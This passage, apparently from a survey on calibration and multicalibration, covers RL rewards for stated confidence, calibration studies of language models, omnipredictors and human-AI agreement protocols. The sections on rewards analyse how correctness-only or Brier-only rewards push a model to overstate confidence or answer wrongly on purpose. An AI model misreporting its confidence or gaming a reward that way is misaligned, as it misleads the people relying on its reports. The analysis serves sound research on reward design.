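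The theorems also assume that the developer minimises the average loss over the whole population, not only over a training sample. This assumption is more reasonable for a language model trained on each document only once, because every document is then new to the model. A model trained repeatedly on a small data set may reduce its training loss by memorising examples.

The real outcome for a language model is whatever somebody wrote next, unlike for a predictor of patient survival, where the outcomes are facts about patients. The guarantee for text is therefore that the model's output resembles its training data, whether or not the data are true. If 30% of the documents that answer a certain medical question repeat a popular mistake, a model that passes every checker will also repeat it about 30% of the time. A model that never made the mistake would be easier to distinguish from the training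 data.

Finally, the results require a proper loss. After next-token training, developers often use reinforcement learning as part of *post-training*. The model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each one, but this reward need not favour true probabilities.

### Rewards for right answers

A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose the model also states its confidence, a probability that its answer is correct. This reward gives it no reason to state its confidence accurately, because the stated number doesn't affect the reward. It also favours guessing over admitting ignorance, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0.

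The incentive is worse if we treat the model's probability of choosing each answer as its confidence. Suppose the evidence supports one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. A model that chooses them at those rates is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but one that always chooses the first is right 60% of the time. Rewarding correctness alone therefore pushes the probability of choosing the first answer towards 1.

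*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a small change that fixes this for a fixed list of options. If the model chooses option a with probability p_a, the reward is 1 − p_a if the option is correct and −p_a if it is not. Let c_a be 1 for a correct option and 0 for an incorrect one. A standard reinforcement-learning update then changes the parameters, on average, in the direction

Σ (c_a − p_a) · ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)²,

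where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters and the sums run over the options. The right-hand side is half the direction that reduces squared error, also known as the *Brier score*. On average, the reward therefore trains the model on a proper loss.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, deal with stated confidence by subtracting a squared-error penalty from the reward for correctness. Let r be the chance that the answer is right and q the stated confidence. The expected reward is

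r − [(q − r)² + r(1 − r)] = r² − (q − r)².

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals r, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then r², which increases with r, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.49 on average by stating 70% confidence and 0.40 by claiming certainty.

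Using the Brier score alone as the reward would not work, because the model could choose answers whose correctness is easy to predict. If an answer has probability r of being right, reporting confidence r earns −r(1 − r) on average, which is −0.21 when r is 70%. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0, the highest possible score. The table gives the expected reward for a serious attempt with truthful confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0 under every reward in the table, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose wherever an entry is negative.

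| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 70% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0.09 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If stating the true chance of being right always maximizes the expected reward, an answer with chance r of being right has expected reward r · f(r) + (1 − r) · g(r). As r increases, this changes at the rate f(r) − g(r), because a small change in the stated confidence has no first-order effect at the optimum.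 So if f is at least g at every confidence, an answer that is more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward. In a sensible scheme, f rises with confidence and g falls, so we only need to check that f is at least g when confidence is close to 0.

If the Brier score has weight w, a right answer with confidence 0 earns 1 − w and a wrong one earns 0, so w must be at most 1 to keep the right answer from earning less. The logarithmic score fails because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0. Setting a minimum confidence solves this, though the score may also need a smaller weight. The problem also occurs in training. When Tan and colleagues rewarded a small language model with a Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

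The same rewards can be described as a quiz with a variable penalty. In a scheme by Kalai and co-authors, a right answer scores 1, a blank scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Suppose a model states its confidence before learning t, and the quiz counts its answer only if that confidence is above t. If t is drawn at random with density proportional to 1 − t, the average score is exactly the combined reward of Damani and colleagues. Misstating the confidence can lower the expected score, because the quiz may leave out an answer whose chance of being right is above t if the model understates it, or count one whose chance is below t if the model overstates it.

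*ConfTuner* (2025) uses a proper score without reinforcement learning, fine-tuning a language model on a version of the Brier score for confidence levels written as tokens. The model minimizes its expected loss by putting all the probability on the token closest to the true chance that its answer is right.

In each case, "true chance" raises the same problem as p*. Once the model has answered a mathematical question, the answer is either right or wrong, and an unlimited model would state a confidence of 0 or 1. A limited model can learn something closer to what the loss-minimisation theorem guarantees. If we hold its answers fixed, we can treat each question with its answer as a case, correctness as the outcome, and the stated confidence as the prediction. Minimising the Brier score over networks of most sizes then gives confidences that are multicalibrated for smaller networks. During reinforcement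 learning the answers change too, so the theorem doesn't apply to the whole process.

Proper scores also differ in how they penalize a model that misses the optimum. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, overstating or understating a 70% chance by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also study a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Stating the true chance is still optimal, but stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by about 0.05. A developer who considers overconfidence more dangerous could choose this reward and accept that an imperfectly trained model will tend to understate its chances.

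## What do measurements on real models show?

Language models are a natural test of the theory of proper losses. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, while later training stages often use other objectives, so we would expect models to be better calibrated before those stages than after. Researchers have also tested multicalibration itself, though nearly always on groups chosen in advance.

### Grouping answers by meaning

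A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but the same answer can have many wordings, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured calibration over meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question, at the model's own probabilities, and grouped those that meant the same thing. For most of the mathematics they compared final results, and elsewhere they used a second language model to group the answers. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's *semantic confidence*, which is calculated without asking the model how sure it is. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has 70% confidence, and likewise at other levels.

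The study includes over 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions come from four datasets: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and facts chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models (SimpleQA). Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions. Five worked examples in the prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (*chain of thought*). Nakkiran and colleagues compared *base* models, which have only next-token pretraining, with *instruct* models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions.

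Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no clear difference to calibration. Models with a billion parameters or fewer got more questions wrong, but their confidence was correspondingly lower.

Many instruct models were overconfident. The most direct evidence that the training objective matters comes from three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model, and the second was trained further on example conversations, still with cross-entropy. The third was also trained with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones and is not a proper loss. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was much worse. This is what the theory would suggest, though the evidence comes from a single family of models.

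Chain of thought spoiled calibration on the mathematics problems even in base models, which became underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence in its most common answer is 60%, and that answer is right. If most problems are like this, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is far lower. Instruct models using chain of thought were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

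### Why meanings might be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results by extending the argument that a model with no easy way to lower its loss must be calibrated. Suppose the model has 70% confidence on a large set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower the total probability of all wordings of its top answer to 60%, and scale up everything else from 30% to 40%. The average loss on these questions would change by

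0.6 · ln(0.7/0.6) − 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023.

They prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to spread the correction over its token probabilities. Let g be the chance that the finished answer will be in the top group if a given token comes next. In this example, the model has to multiply each token's probability by 1 − 0.36g and then rescale. If the top answer is Paris, the token "Paris" has g = 1 and its probability falls by a seventh, while "Rome" has g = 0 and its probability rises by a third. If starting with "The" leaves the chance of Paris at 70%, the probability of "The" stays the same.

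The correction is therefore easy only if the model can estimate g before it writes the answer. It can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not for a problem that takes ten lines of working. This would explain why chain of thought breaks calibration.

Two steps of this explanation are unproved. Nakkiran and colleagues show that a small circuit can make the correction when given the values of g, but not that training would find one. They also assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Błasiok and colleagues proved something similar only for networks that reach nearly the lowest loss possible for their size. The argument also requires the test questions to resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions.

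To test the explanation, researchers measured how well a model can predict its own answers. They added an *adapter*, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained the adapter on GSM8K to immediately produce the final answer that the original model would have reached, whether right or wrong. Testing three response styles per model gave 15 measurements. Calibration error was low where the adapter closely matched the model's distribution of answers. Both the calibration and the match were poor with chain of thought, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

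Since the adapter never needs the correct answers, the same method could indicate miscalibration on questions whose answers nobody knows. But the evidence is thin, because all 15 measurements come from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern comes from the difference between direct answers and chain of thought.

### Rewarding models for accurate confidence

Measuring semantic confidence takes many samples per question. A model can instead state its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues train it to do this accurately with a reward equal to correctness minus a squared-error penalty on the stated confidence. They tested this reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment they trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of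 the questions, so that the model would often have to answer without enough evidence. In the other experiment they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the models on five or six datasets from outside the training task.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, unseen tasks | Calibration error, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
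| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness plus Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the model rewarded only for correctness was wrong on 37% of questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, as we would expect if it claimed near-certainty every time. Its calibration error fell during training only because it got more answers right. The combined reward removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

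A model can have a calibration error of only 0.03 even if its stated confidence isn't very informative. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% would have no calibration error, and its average squared error would be 0.235. The trained model's average squared error was 0.21, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

Damani and colleagues also had the models write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number, but this made less difference than the reward. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for correctness reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model with the combined reward raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

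On unseen tasks, the trained models had a calibration error of 0.21, about half that of the other models but still large. They also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. In the mathematics experiment, first training the model to imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis reduced the error on unseen tasks further, from 0.25 to 0.18. But it also lowered accuracy on those tasks to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

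Researchers have since proposed several extensions. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels that the model gives during training, so a model that almost always gives 95% has little chance to learn when to give 40%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning the model on targets that span the full confidence range, and evaluates the method on 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model give its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about several possible answers instead of only the most likely one.

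A model that is calibrated overall can still be overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models and found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Calibration can also vary with the language of the question. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared eight model families in over 100 languages and found that Llama 3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a family designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them.

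### Does correcting for groups help?

These are the kinds of error that multicalibration should remove. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues reported the first large study of whether it does so in practice. They used five tabular datasets (such as census and credit records), two text datasets and two image datasets. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or product reviews that mention books, and measured the smooth calibration error of the worst group. On the tabular datasets alone, they ran multicalibration algorithms over 40,000 times on more than 1,000 trained models.

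Models that were already calibrated overall gained little from multicalibration. On a dataset of medical visits, the worst group's error for a simple neural network was 0.086. The better of two multicalibration algorithms reduced it to 0.076, a difference within the noise, and the 2017 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues raised it to 0.104. Multicalibration reduced the error of naive Bayes, a simple method that tends to give extreme probabilities, from 0.287 to 0.104. But *isotonic regression*, which fits a single rising curve to the predictions and ignores groups, achieved most of that reduction, lowering the error to 0.122.

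The gains were larger for text and images. The worst group's error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects tumours in tissue images, and from 0.06 to 0.043 for a small language model that flags toxic comments. For the language model, isotonic regression did better, reducing the error to 0.032. Correcting for groups also uses data that could otherwise have trained the model. On one mortgage dataset, the split of the data that gave the lowest group error reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

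These results fit the theorem that loss minimisation tends to produce multicalibration, at least for the neural networks trained on tables. But they are weak evidence for it, because the theorem covers every test that a smaller network can compute, and the study checked at most 20 groups per dataset.

The choice of groups is less obvious for language models. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) formed groups in two ways. They clustered similar prompts automatically, and they had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was about mathematics. They then corrected the confidence scores of four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six question-answering datasets.

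Multicalibration reduced the average squared error on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, from 0.305 to 0.225. But plain calibration with a fitted S-shaped curve reached 0.228, so the groups contributed very little to the average improvement. They mattered more within some subjects, such as security, where the average squared calibration error was 0.149 before correction, 0.038 after plain calibration and 0.024 after multicalibration. The error for religion was still 0.064 after multicalibration, which corresponds to predictions that are typically off by about 25 percentage points. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that their guarantees hold for prompts like those in the calibration data, not for prompts designed by an adversary.

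More recent work looks for groups in the model's reasoning. In one example from *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) calibrated Qwen3-8B's confidence scores by topic, then looked at new answers to computer-security questions where the score was between 70% and 80%. The scores seemed accurate, since they averaged 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise. About two-fifths of the answers were in the less accurate group, so scores that were too high for that group and too low for the rest nearly cancelled out.

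Fedorova and colleagues therefore had a language model answer a fixed list of questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and used the answers to define additional groups. On four question-answering datasets, this lowered the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting for topics alone. Correcting for the reasoning groups alone also improved calibration across topics, even though the algorithm was never given the topics. The method can work even if the reasoning doesn't faithfully record how the model reached its answer, as long as its features correlate with mistakes. The scores are not used to train the model, so they give it no incentive to disguise its reasoning.

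### Multicalibration in large systems

Engineers at Meta found it difficult to say in advance which groups to protect. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a list of features, such as age and country. The method treats the current prediction as one more feature and fits a set of small decision trees to the prediction errors. The trees pick out regions where the predictions are wrong. One region might be users under 25 in one country with predictions between 0.2 and 0.3. Correcting the predictions in one region can make them worse in another, so the method repeats the process with the new predictions until the loss on separate data stops falling.

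Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million records, starting each time from logistic regression. Over a large set of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56.1% on average, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the 2017 algorithm. On short lists of hand-picked groups, MCGrad reduced the error by 54%, compared with 51% for another tree-based method that was given the groups directly.

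The MCGrad study by Tax and colleagues measures the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration in the group where it is strongest, not the size of the error. If the error stays the same and the data grow a hundredfold, the score rises tenfold. This may partly explain why the study found much larger benefits than Hansen and colleagues did. Five of its datasets have more than a million records, while the largest table Hansen and colleagues used had about 200,000.

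The method now runs on hundreds of Meta's models and produces over a million predictions per second. In live trials, it significantly outperformed *Platt scaling*, which passes the predictions through a fitted S-shaped curve, on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling can be a weak baseline, though. In one test in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), on a model that predicted laptop ownership from census data, Platt scaling raised the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.41, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032.

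In a separate evaluation of 120 production models, MCGrad reduced the ordinary calibration error of 86% of them, with a median change of −54%. The median reduction in cross-entropy was only 1.4%. For the worst-affected tenth, calibration error rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers set up the training and test data. They also caution that MCGrad can do harm if the population changes after training. It handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and they have not tried it on text or images.

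### A few groups or every small test

The definitions require a predictor to pass every test up to a given size, and no experiment comes close to checking them all. Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on four datasets, which amounts to four groups. They note that their explanation would extend to multicalibration across datasets if the model can easily identify which dataset a question comes from. They measured only the confidence in the most common answer. They don't expect the whole distribution over answers to be calibrated, because the model would have to have learned too many possible corrections.

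An unlimited checker can find errors in any imperfect predictor, so the practical question is which errors a moderately sized checker could be trained to find.

No published study seems to have searched a current language model for errors that nobody specified. MCGrad does run such a search, but on tables of features. Fedorova and colleagues studied a recent language model, but their algorithm could only choose among topics and answers to their preset questions. Nakkiran and colleagues' adapter predicts what the model will say, not whether it is right.

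Damani and colleagues came close for a different purpose. They fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read a question and the solution of the correctness-only model and estimate the chance that the solution was right. Let q be the first model's stated confidence, f the second model's estimate, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right. Then

E[(q − y)²] − E[(f − y)²] = 2E[(f − q)(y − q)] − E[(f − q)²].

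If f has a lower squared error than q, the test that weights each case by f − q has a bias of at least half the difference between their squared errors. On HotpotQA, the squared errors were 0.37 for q and 0.22 for f, so the bias was at least 0.075. Such a powerful checker was unnecessary here, because q was so overconfident that comparing its average confidence with its accuracy would have been enough.

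A more informative experiment would train a second model to check the one that had learned to state its confidence accurately. This checker would receive the question, the reasoning, the answer and the stated confidence, and learn to predict the remaining error y − q. If its predictions correlated with the real errors on new questions, that would reveal a violation of multicalibration, even if nobody could describe the group of questions on which it occurs.

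## What can a limited judge safely do with predictions that pass its tests?

People usually want probabilities in order to decide something, such as whether to approve a loan or accept a change to a program. Let ℓ(y, a) be the judge's loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. The judge follows a rule that chooses an action a(i) for each case i, using the case, the prediction or both. Since y is 0 or 1,

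ℓ(y, a) = ℓ(0, a) + y · (ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a)).

Before any outcomes are known, the judge can work out a *predicted loss* by treating p(i) as the true probability, which means replacing y with p(i) in this formula. Subtracting and averaging over cases gives

real loss − predicted loss = E[(y − p(i)) · (ℓ(1, a(i)) − ℓ(0, a(i)))].

The last factor depends only on the case and its prediction. Dividing it by its largest possible size, B, gives a multicalibration test. If the predictor passes this test with tolerance γ, the judge's average loss is within Bγ of the predicted loss. The class of tests only has to include the test built from the judge's own rule and loss.

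The same formula applies to rules that the judge considers but doesn't use. Suppose the judge always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss, called the *best response*, and let c be a rival rule. If the tests for both rules are in the class, then

real loss of c
≥ predicted loss of c − Bγ
≥ predicted loss of the best response − Bγ
≥ real loss of the best response − 2Bγ.

The middle step holds because the best response minimises the predicted loss on every case. So the judge can act as if the predictions were true and lose at most 2Bγ more than the rival rule, even if the predictions are far from p*. For example, with the hidden halves and the constant prediction 1/2, a judge who loses 1 for each wrong guess will lose 0.5 on average, exactly as predicted. No efficient rule does noticeably better, although somebody who knew p* would lose nothing.

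### One predictor, two judges

Suppose an AI system proposes software changes, and a calibrated predictor gives the probability that each change is correct. Two teams use the predictor, one building prototypes and the other building pacemakers. For both teams, rejecting a correct change has a loss of 1. Approving a faulty change has a loss of 1 for the prototype team and 9 for the pacemaker team.

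Approving an incorrect change has a loss of F, and rejecting a correct one has a loss of 1. If a change is correct with probability v, the average loss is (1 − v) · F for approving it and v for rejecting it. The best response is therefore to approve when v is at least F/(F + 1), which is 0.5 for the prototype team and 0.9 for the pacemaker team. The table shows what each team does and how much each group of changes adds to its average loss.

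| Prediction | Share of changes | Prototype team | Pacemaker team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | approves, 0.02 | approves, 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 40% | approves, 0.12 | rejects, 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 20% | rejects, 0.04 | rejects, 0.04 |
| Average loss | | 0.18 | 0.50 |

A system that only gave the prototype team's verdicts would be much less useful to the pacemaker team. Of the changes the prototype team approves, 82.5% are correct, which is below the pacemaker team's threshold, so the pacemaker team would have to reject every change, at an average loss of 0.70.

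Calibration is enough to make the losses in the table accurate, because both teams' rules use only the prediction, but another rule could still be better. Suppose half of the changes predicted at 0.7 are short, and that 95% of the short ones and 45% of the long ones are correct. If the pacemaker team approved the short ones and rejected the long ones, its average loss would fall from 0.50 to 0.40. But the predicted loss of this rule is 0.90, so the team has no reason to try it. The gap of 0.50 between the rule's predicted and actual loss is the size of the predictor's bias on a test that gives weight −9 to approved changes and 1 to rejected ones. If the predictor had passed this test, the rule's predicted loss would have been accurate, and the team could have seen that the rule was better.

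### Omnipredictors

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *omnipredictor* for a predictor that serves many judges at once. It is defined for a family of losses and a benchmark class of rules. For every loss in the family, some simple function of its predictions does nearly as well as the best rule in the class for that loss. This function is essentially the best response to the predictions, so a judge with a new loss from the family doesn't need to retrain anything or look at the data again.

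One of their examples shows why a simpler model can't do this. Each case has two features, x₁ and x₂, between 0.1 and 1, and the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The prototype team should approve when x₁ ≥ x₂, and the pacemaker team when x₁ ≥ 9x₂. These boundaries have different slopes, so the teams can't both get the right rule by applying different cut-offs to the same weighted sum of the features.

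Gopalan and colleagues' main result is that multicalibration for a class of rules gives an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too quickly with the action. (A loss is convex if the loss from the average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses.) This holds because, among cases with the same prediction v, multicalibration implies that a benchmark rule's average action is about the same when the outcome is 1 as when it is 0. By convexity, always taking that average action would give no more loss than the rule's varying actions. So on these cases the rule does no better than a constant action, and the best constant action is the best response to v. The result can fail for losses that aren't convex.

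This proof doesn't use artificial outcomes. The shorter argument at the start of this section comes from Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*. They define *loss OI*, which requires the difference between a rival rule's loss and the best response's loss to be about the same on real and artificial outcomes. It follows from two simpler conditions:

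- *Decision OI* requires the real and predicted losses of the best response to agree. The test's weights depend only on the prediction, so calibration is enough.
- *Hypothesis OI* requires the same for every rival rule. The weights depend only on the case, so this is a form of multiaccuracy.

When the rival rules choose between two actions, calibration plus multiaccuracy for those rules gives loss OI for every bounded loss. If the rules can take many actions, the multiaccuracy tests may need to come from a much richer class. Where calibration plus multiaccuracy is enough, it can take much less computation than multicalibration. If a weak agnostic learner finds tests with correlation at least τ and the permitted error is α, the best bounds in the 2022 paper were about 1/τ² calls to the learner for calibration plus multiaccuracy and 1/(α²τ⁴) for multicalibration. When α and τ are both 0.1,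 these bounds are 100 and one million calls, ignoring constants.

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor need not satisfy any of these conditions, and can even have the wrong average. The construction starts from a predictor like the constant 1/2 for the hidden halves. Moving any prediction closer to the true probability can't make the best response worse, so we can raise the predictions to 1 on the half with outcome 1 and leave the rest at 1/2. The average prediction is then 0.75, though only half of the outcomes are 1.

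A judge who loses 1 for a false approval and 3 for a false rejection approves whenever the prediction is at least 0.25. Here the judge approves everything, with a predicted loss of 0.25 but a real loss of 0.5. The omniprediction guarantee still holds, because no efficient rule does noticeably better than 0.5. Judges who need to know their losses in advance therefore need more than an omnipredictor. Loss OI is sufficient, and Casacuberta and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the loss, it is equivalent to a form of calibration plus multiaccuracy.

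### The price of serving every judge

The 2022 method needed about ε⁻¹⁰ records to come within ε of the best rule for every loss, while a single loss needs about ε⁻². In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) removed almost all of this difference for a very broad family of losses, including all bounded convex and proper ones. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the benchmark class, at ε = 0.05 the 2022 rate is about 10 trillion records, the single-loss rate is 400, and the rate for full multicalibration is 8,000. Okoroafor and colleagues' efficient predictor makes some random choices when it predicts.

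A judge needs less data if it tests calibration only as far as decisions require. A judge with two actions switches between them at one threshold, and every bounded proper loss behaves like a mixture of such decisions. So tests that return 1 for predictions below some threshold and −1 for those above it are enough to guarantee decision OI.

Smooth calibration error would not be a safe substitute for these tests. Suppose we swap the outcomes in the earlier example, so that they are always 1 when the prediction is 0.499 and always 0 when it is 0.501. The smooth calibration error is still tiny, but the prototype team, which switches at 0.5, gets every case wrong, with a predicted loss of 0.499 and a real loss of 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes a good measure as both *actionable*, meaning it limits the harm to anyone who acts on the predictions,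 and *testable*, meaning a small sample is enough to estimate it.

### Decision calibration

Full calibration takes an especially large amount of data to check when there are many possible outcomes. If a model gives probabilities for 20 diagnoses, rounded to tenths, there are about 20 million possible predictions, and checking each one would require a separate group of patients. But a doctor choosing among three treatments divides all these predictions into only three sets, one for each treatment.

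*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines *decision calibration* for a given family of losses. The predictions must give the correct average loss for a decision-maker with any loss in the family, even one who chooses actions by the rule that is best for another loss in the family. Decision-makers then know their average loss in advance, and none could do better by using a rule designed for someone else's loss. If the number of actions is limited, the number of records needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, whereas full calibration can need exponentially many. Zhao and colleagues recalibrated neural networks that classify skin lesions and everyday images, and their method led to better decisions and more accurate loss estimates than existing recalibration methods.

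Decision calibration also shows which decisions a weaker form of calibration can support. Many developers check only whether the probability of the most likely label is calibrated. That is enough for someone who either names a label or says "I don't know" for a fixed penalty, but not for a doctor who considers a missed melanoma much worse than a missed wart.

Some decision-makers want to know whether they should have consistently replaced one action with another, for example by operating on every patient they had decided to monitor. Decision OI doesn't answer this, because it compares predicted and real losses only for the actions taken. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) uses a stricter condition. Among the cases where a decision-maker takes a given action, the predicted loss of every available action must match its real loss.

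### Judges with information of their own

A doctor who has examined a patient knows things that the predictor doesn't. Acting on the prediction alone would waste this knowledge, and calibration doesn't show how to combine the two. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which better calibrated AI confidence did not lead people to better decisions. It cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez's explanation that the AI's confidence should also be calibrated at each level of the person's own confidence. This is multicalibration with groups defined by the person's confidence.

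*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a test of this idea in which 703 people played an online card game with an AI model's help. Adjusting the model's confidence to be multicalibrated with respect to the players' own confidence improved the results of their decisions.

Other ways of combining people and models work less well in theory. Nalisnick and colleagues show that two standard methods of merging a person's answer with a model's probabilities preserve the model's calibration but not the person's. These methods use only the person's answer, which doesn't show how sure the person was. Another option is a system that sends each case to either the person or the model, but this requires identifying where each is more accurate. That generally isn't possible if the person relies on information the system can't observe.

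### Reaching agreement by exchanging predictions

A person and a model can also exchange predictions until they agree. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol in which a new case arrives each day. The model states a probability, the person replies with their own, and they take turns until two successive probabilities differ by at most ε. The protocol relies on *conversation calibration*, which means that on the days when one party replies to a prediction of v′ with v, the outcome must be 1 a fraction v of the time.

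Let p_old be one party's number and p_new the other's reply. The reply is correct on average given both numbers, so

E[(p_old − y)²] − E[(p_new − y)²] = E[(p_new − p_old)²].

Any disagreement therefore makes the reply more accurate than the prediction before it. If the parties still differ by more than ε on a fraction δ of all days, the reply lowers the average squared error by at least ε²δ. This can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times, because the error starts at no more than 1. With ε = δ = 0.1, the parties agree to within 0.1 on at least 90% of days within 1,000 messages, and their final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones. That is too many messages for a real conversation, but it is a worst-case limit. If the parties exchange only recommended actions, and stop when each considers the other's action at most ε worse than its own, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 messages.

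Collina and colleagues show how to make any model satisfy its half of the condition, whoever it is talking to. They assume that the person satisfies the other half. This assumption is weaker than perfect rationality, since the person's numbers only need to be right on average given the last two numbers, not the whole conversation. But Nalisnick and colleagues note that people are typically not good at stating calibrated confidence. If the person is badly calibrated, the equation no longer holds for their replies, and those replies can make the predictions worse.

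Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the parties have used all their information. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one toss of a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the tosses differ. Both predict 1/2 and agree at once, though together they could have known the outcome. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules this out. Whenever a rule using both parties' information is more accurate than a constant guess, some rule using only one party's information must also be at least slightly more accurate than a constant guess. Linear rules satisfy this condition, because a weighted sum of both parties' features can correlate with the outcome only if at least one party's part of the sum does.

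Under this condition, a suitable protocol reaches predictions with about as little squared error as the best linear rule on the combined features, although neither party sees the other's features. But the protocol requires more of the person than conversation calibration. For each pair of successive numbers, the person's predictions must be at least as accurate as the best linear rule on the features the person sees.

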